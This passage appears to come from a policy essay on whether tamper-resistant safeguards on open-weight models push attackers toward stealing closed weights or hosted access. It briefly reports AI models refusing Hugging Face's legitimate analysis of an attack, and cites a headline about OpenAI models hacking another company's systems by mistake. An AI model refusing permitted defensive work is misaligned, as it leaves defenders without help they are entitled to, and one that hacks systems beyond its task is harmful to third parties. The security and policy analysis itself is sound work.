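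### Would better-protected open models encourage theft?

Making open models harder to misuse could push some attackers towards closed ones. In the example, if a durable safeguard cost $20 million to remove, the state would spend less by stealing a closed model for $10 million. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that current hardware protections such as confidential computing were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, so the state might well succeed. But no existing safeguard is known to cost nearly that much to remove. States also have stronger reasons to steal a frontier model, such as gaining abilities that no open model has.

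A safeguard could also create a market for stolen weights at prices far below the cost of the theft. If tampering with an open model costs $100, nobody has reason to pay more than that for an equally capable stolen one. If tampering costs $50,000, a thief who spent $10 million could recover the money by selling to 200 buyers at that price. But the first few buyers could resell or leak the files, which would ruin the thief's business. There is no public evidence of such a market, or of any theft that a safeguard on an open model provoked.

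Attackers displaced by tamper-resistant open releases would more likely turn to hosted models, where there is evidence that access is both stolen and resold. Gaining access can require little technical skill. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group that accessed Claude Mythos Preview in April combined a contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at another company. The developer's filters usually still apply to such access, so it is a poor replacement for unprotected weights when someone wants help that the filters block.

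Good open models might reduce demand for stolen ones by meeting legitimate needs. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, reported that Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 to analyse the July 2026 attack after Anthropic's models had refused. Hugging Face said that running the model on its own machines also meant no attacker data or credentials left the company. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes", without having to apply to a vetted programme (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, 2026).

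Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 is good evidence that honest users need capable open models, but little evidence that such models reduce theft, because Hugging Face almost certainly would not have stolen a model if GLM 5.2 had not existed. Open models could still reduce theft indirectly by lowering the price that anyone would pay for stolen weights. They might also weaken the motive of an insider who wants to leak a model because powerful AI is closed. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

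Durable safeguards could also weaken this benefit. Hugging Face could have adjusted a model with ordinary refusals, but a model that had never learned how attacks work might have been useless to it that week. The conflict is probably smaller for weapons biology, where far fewer people urgently and legitimately need that knowledge.
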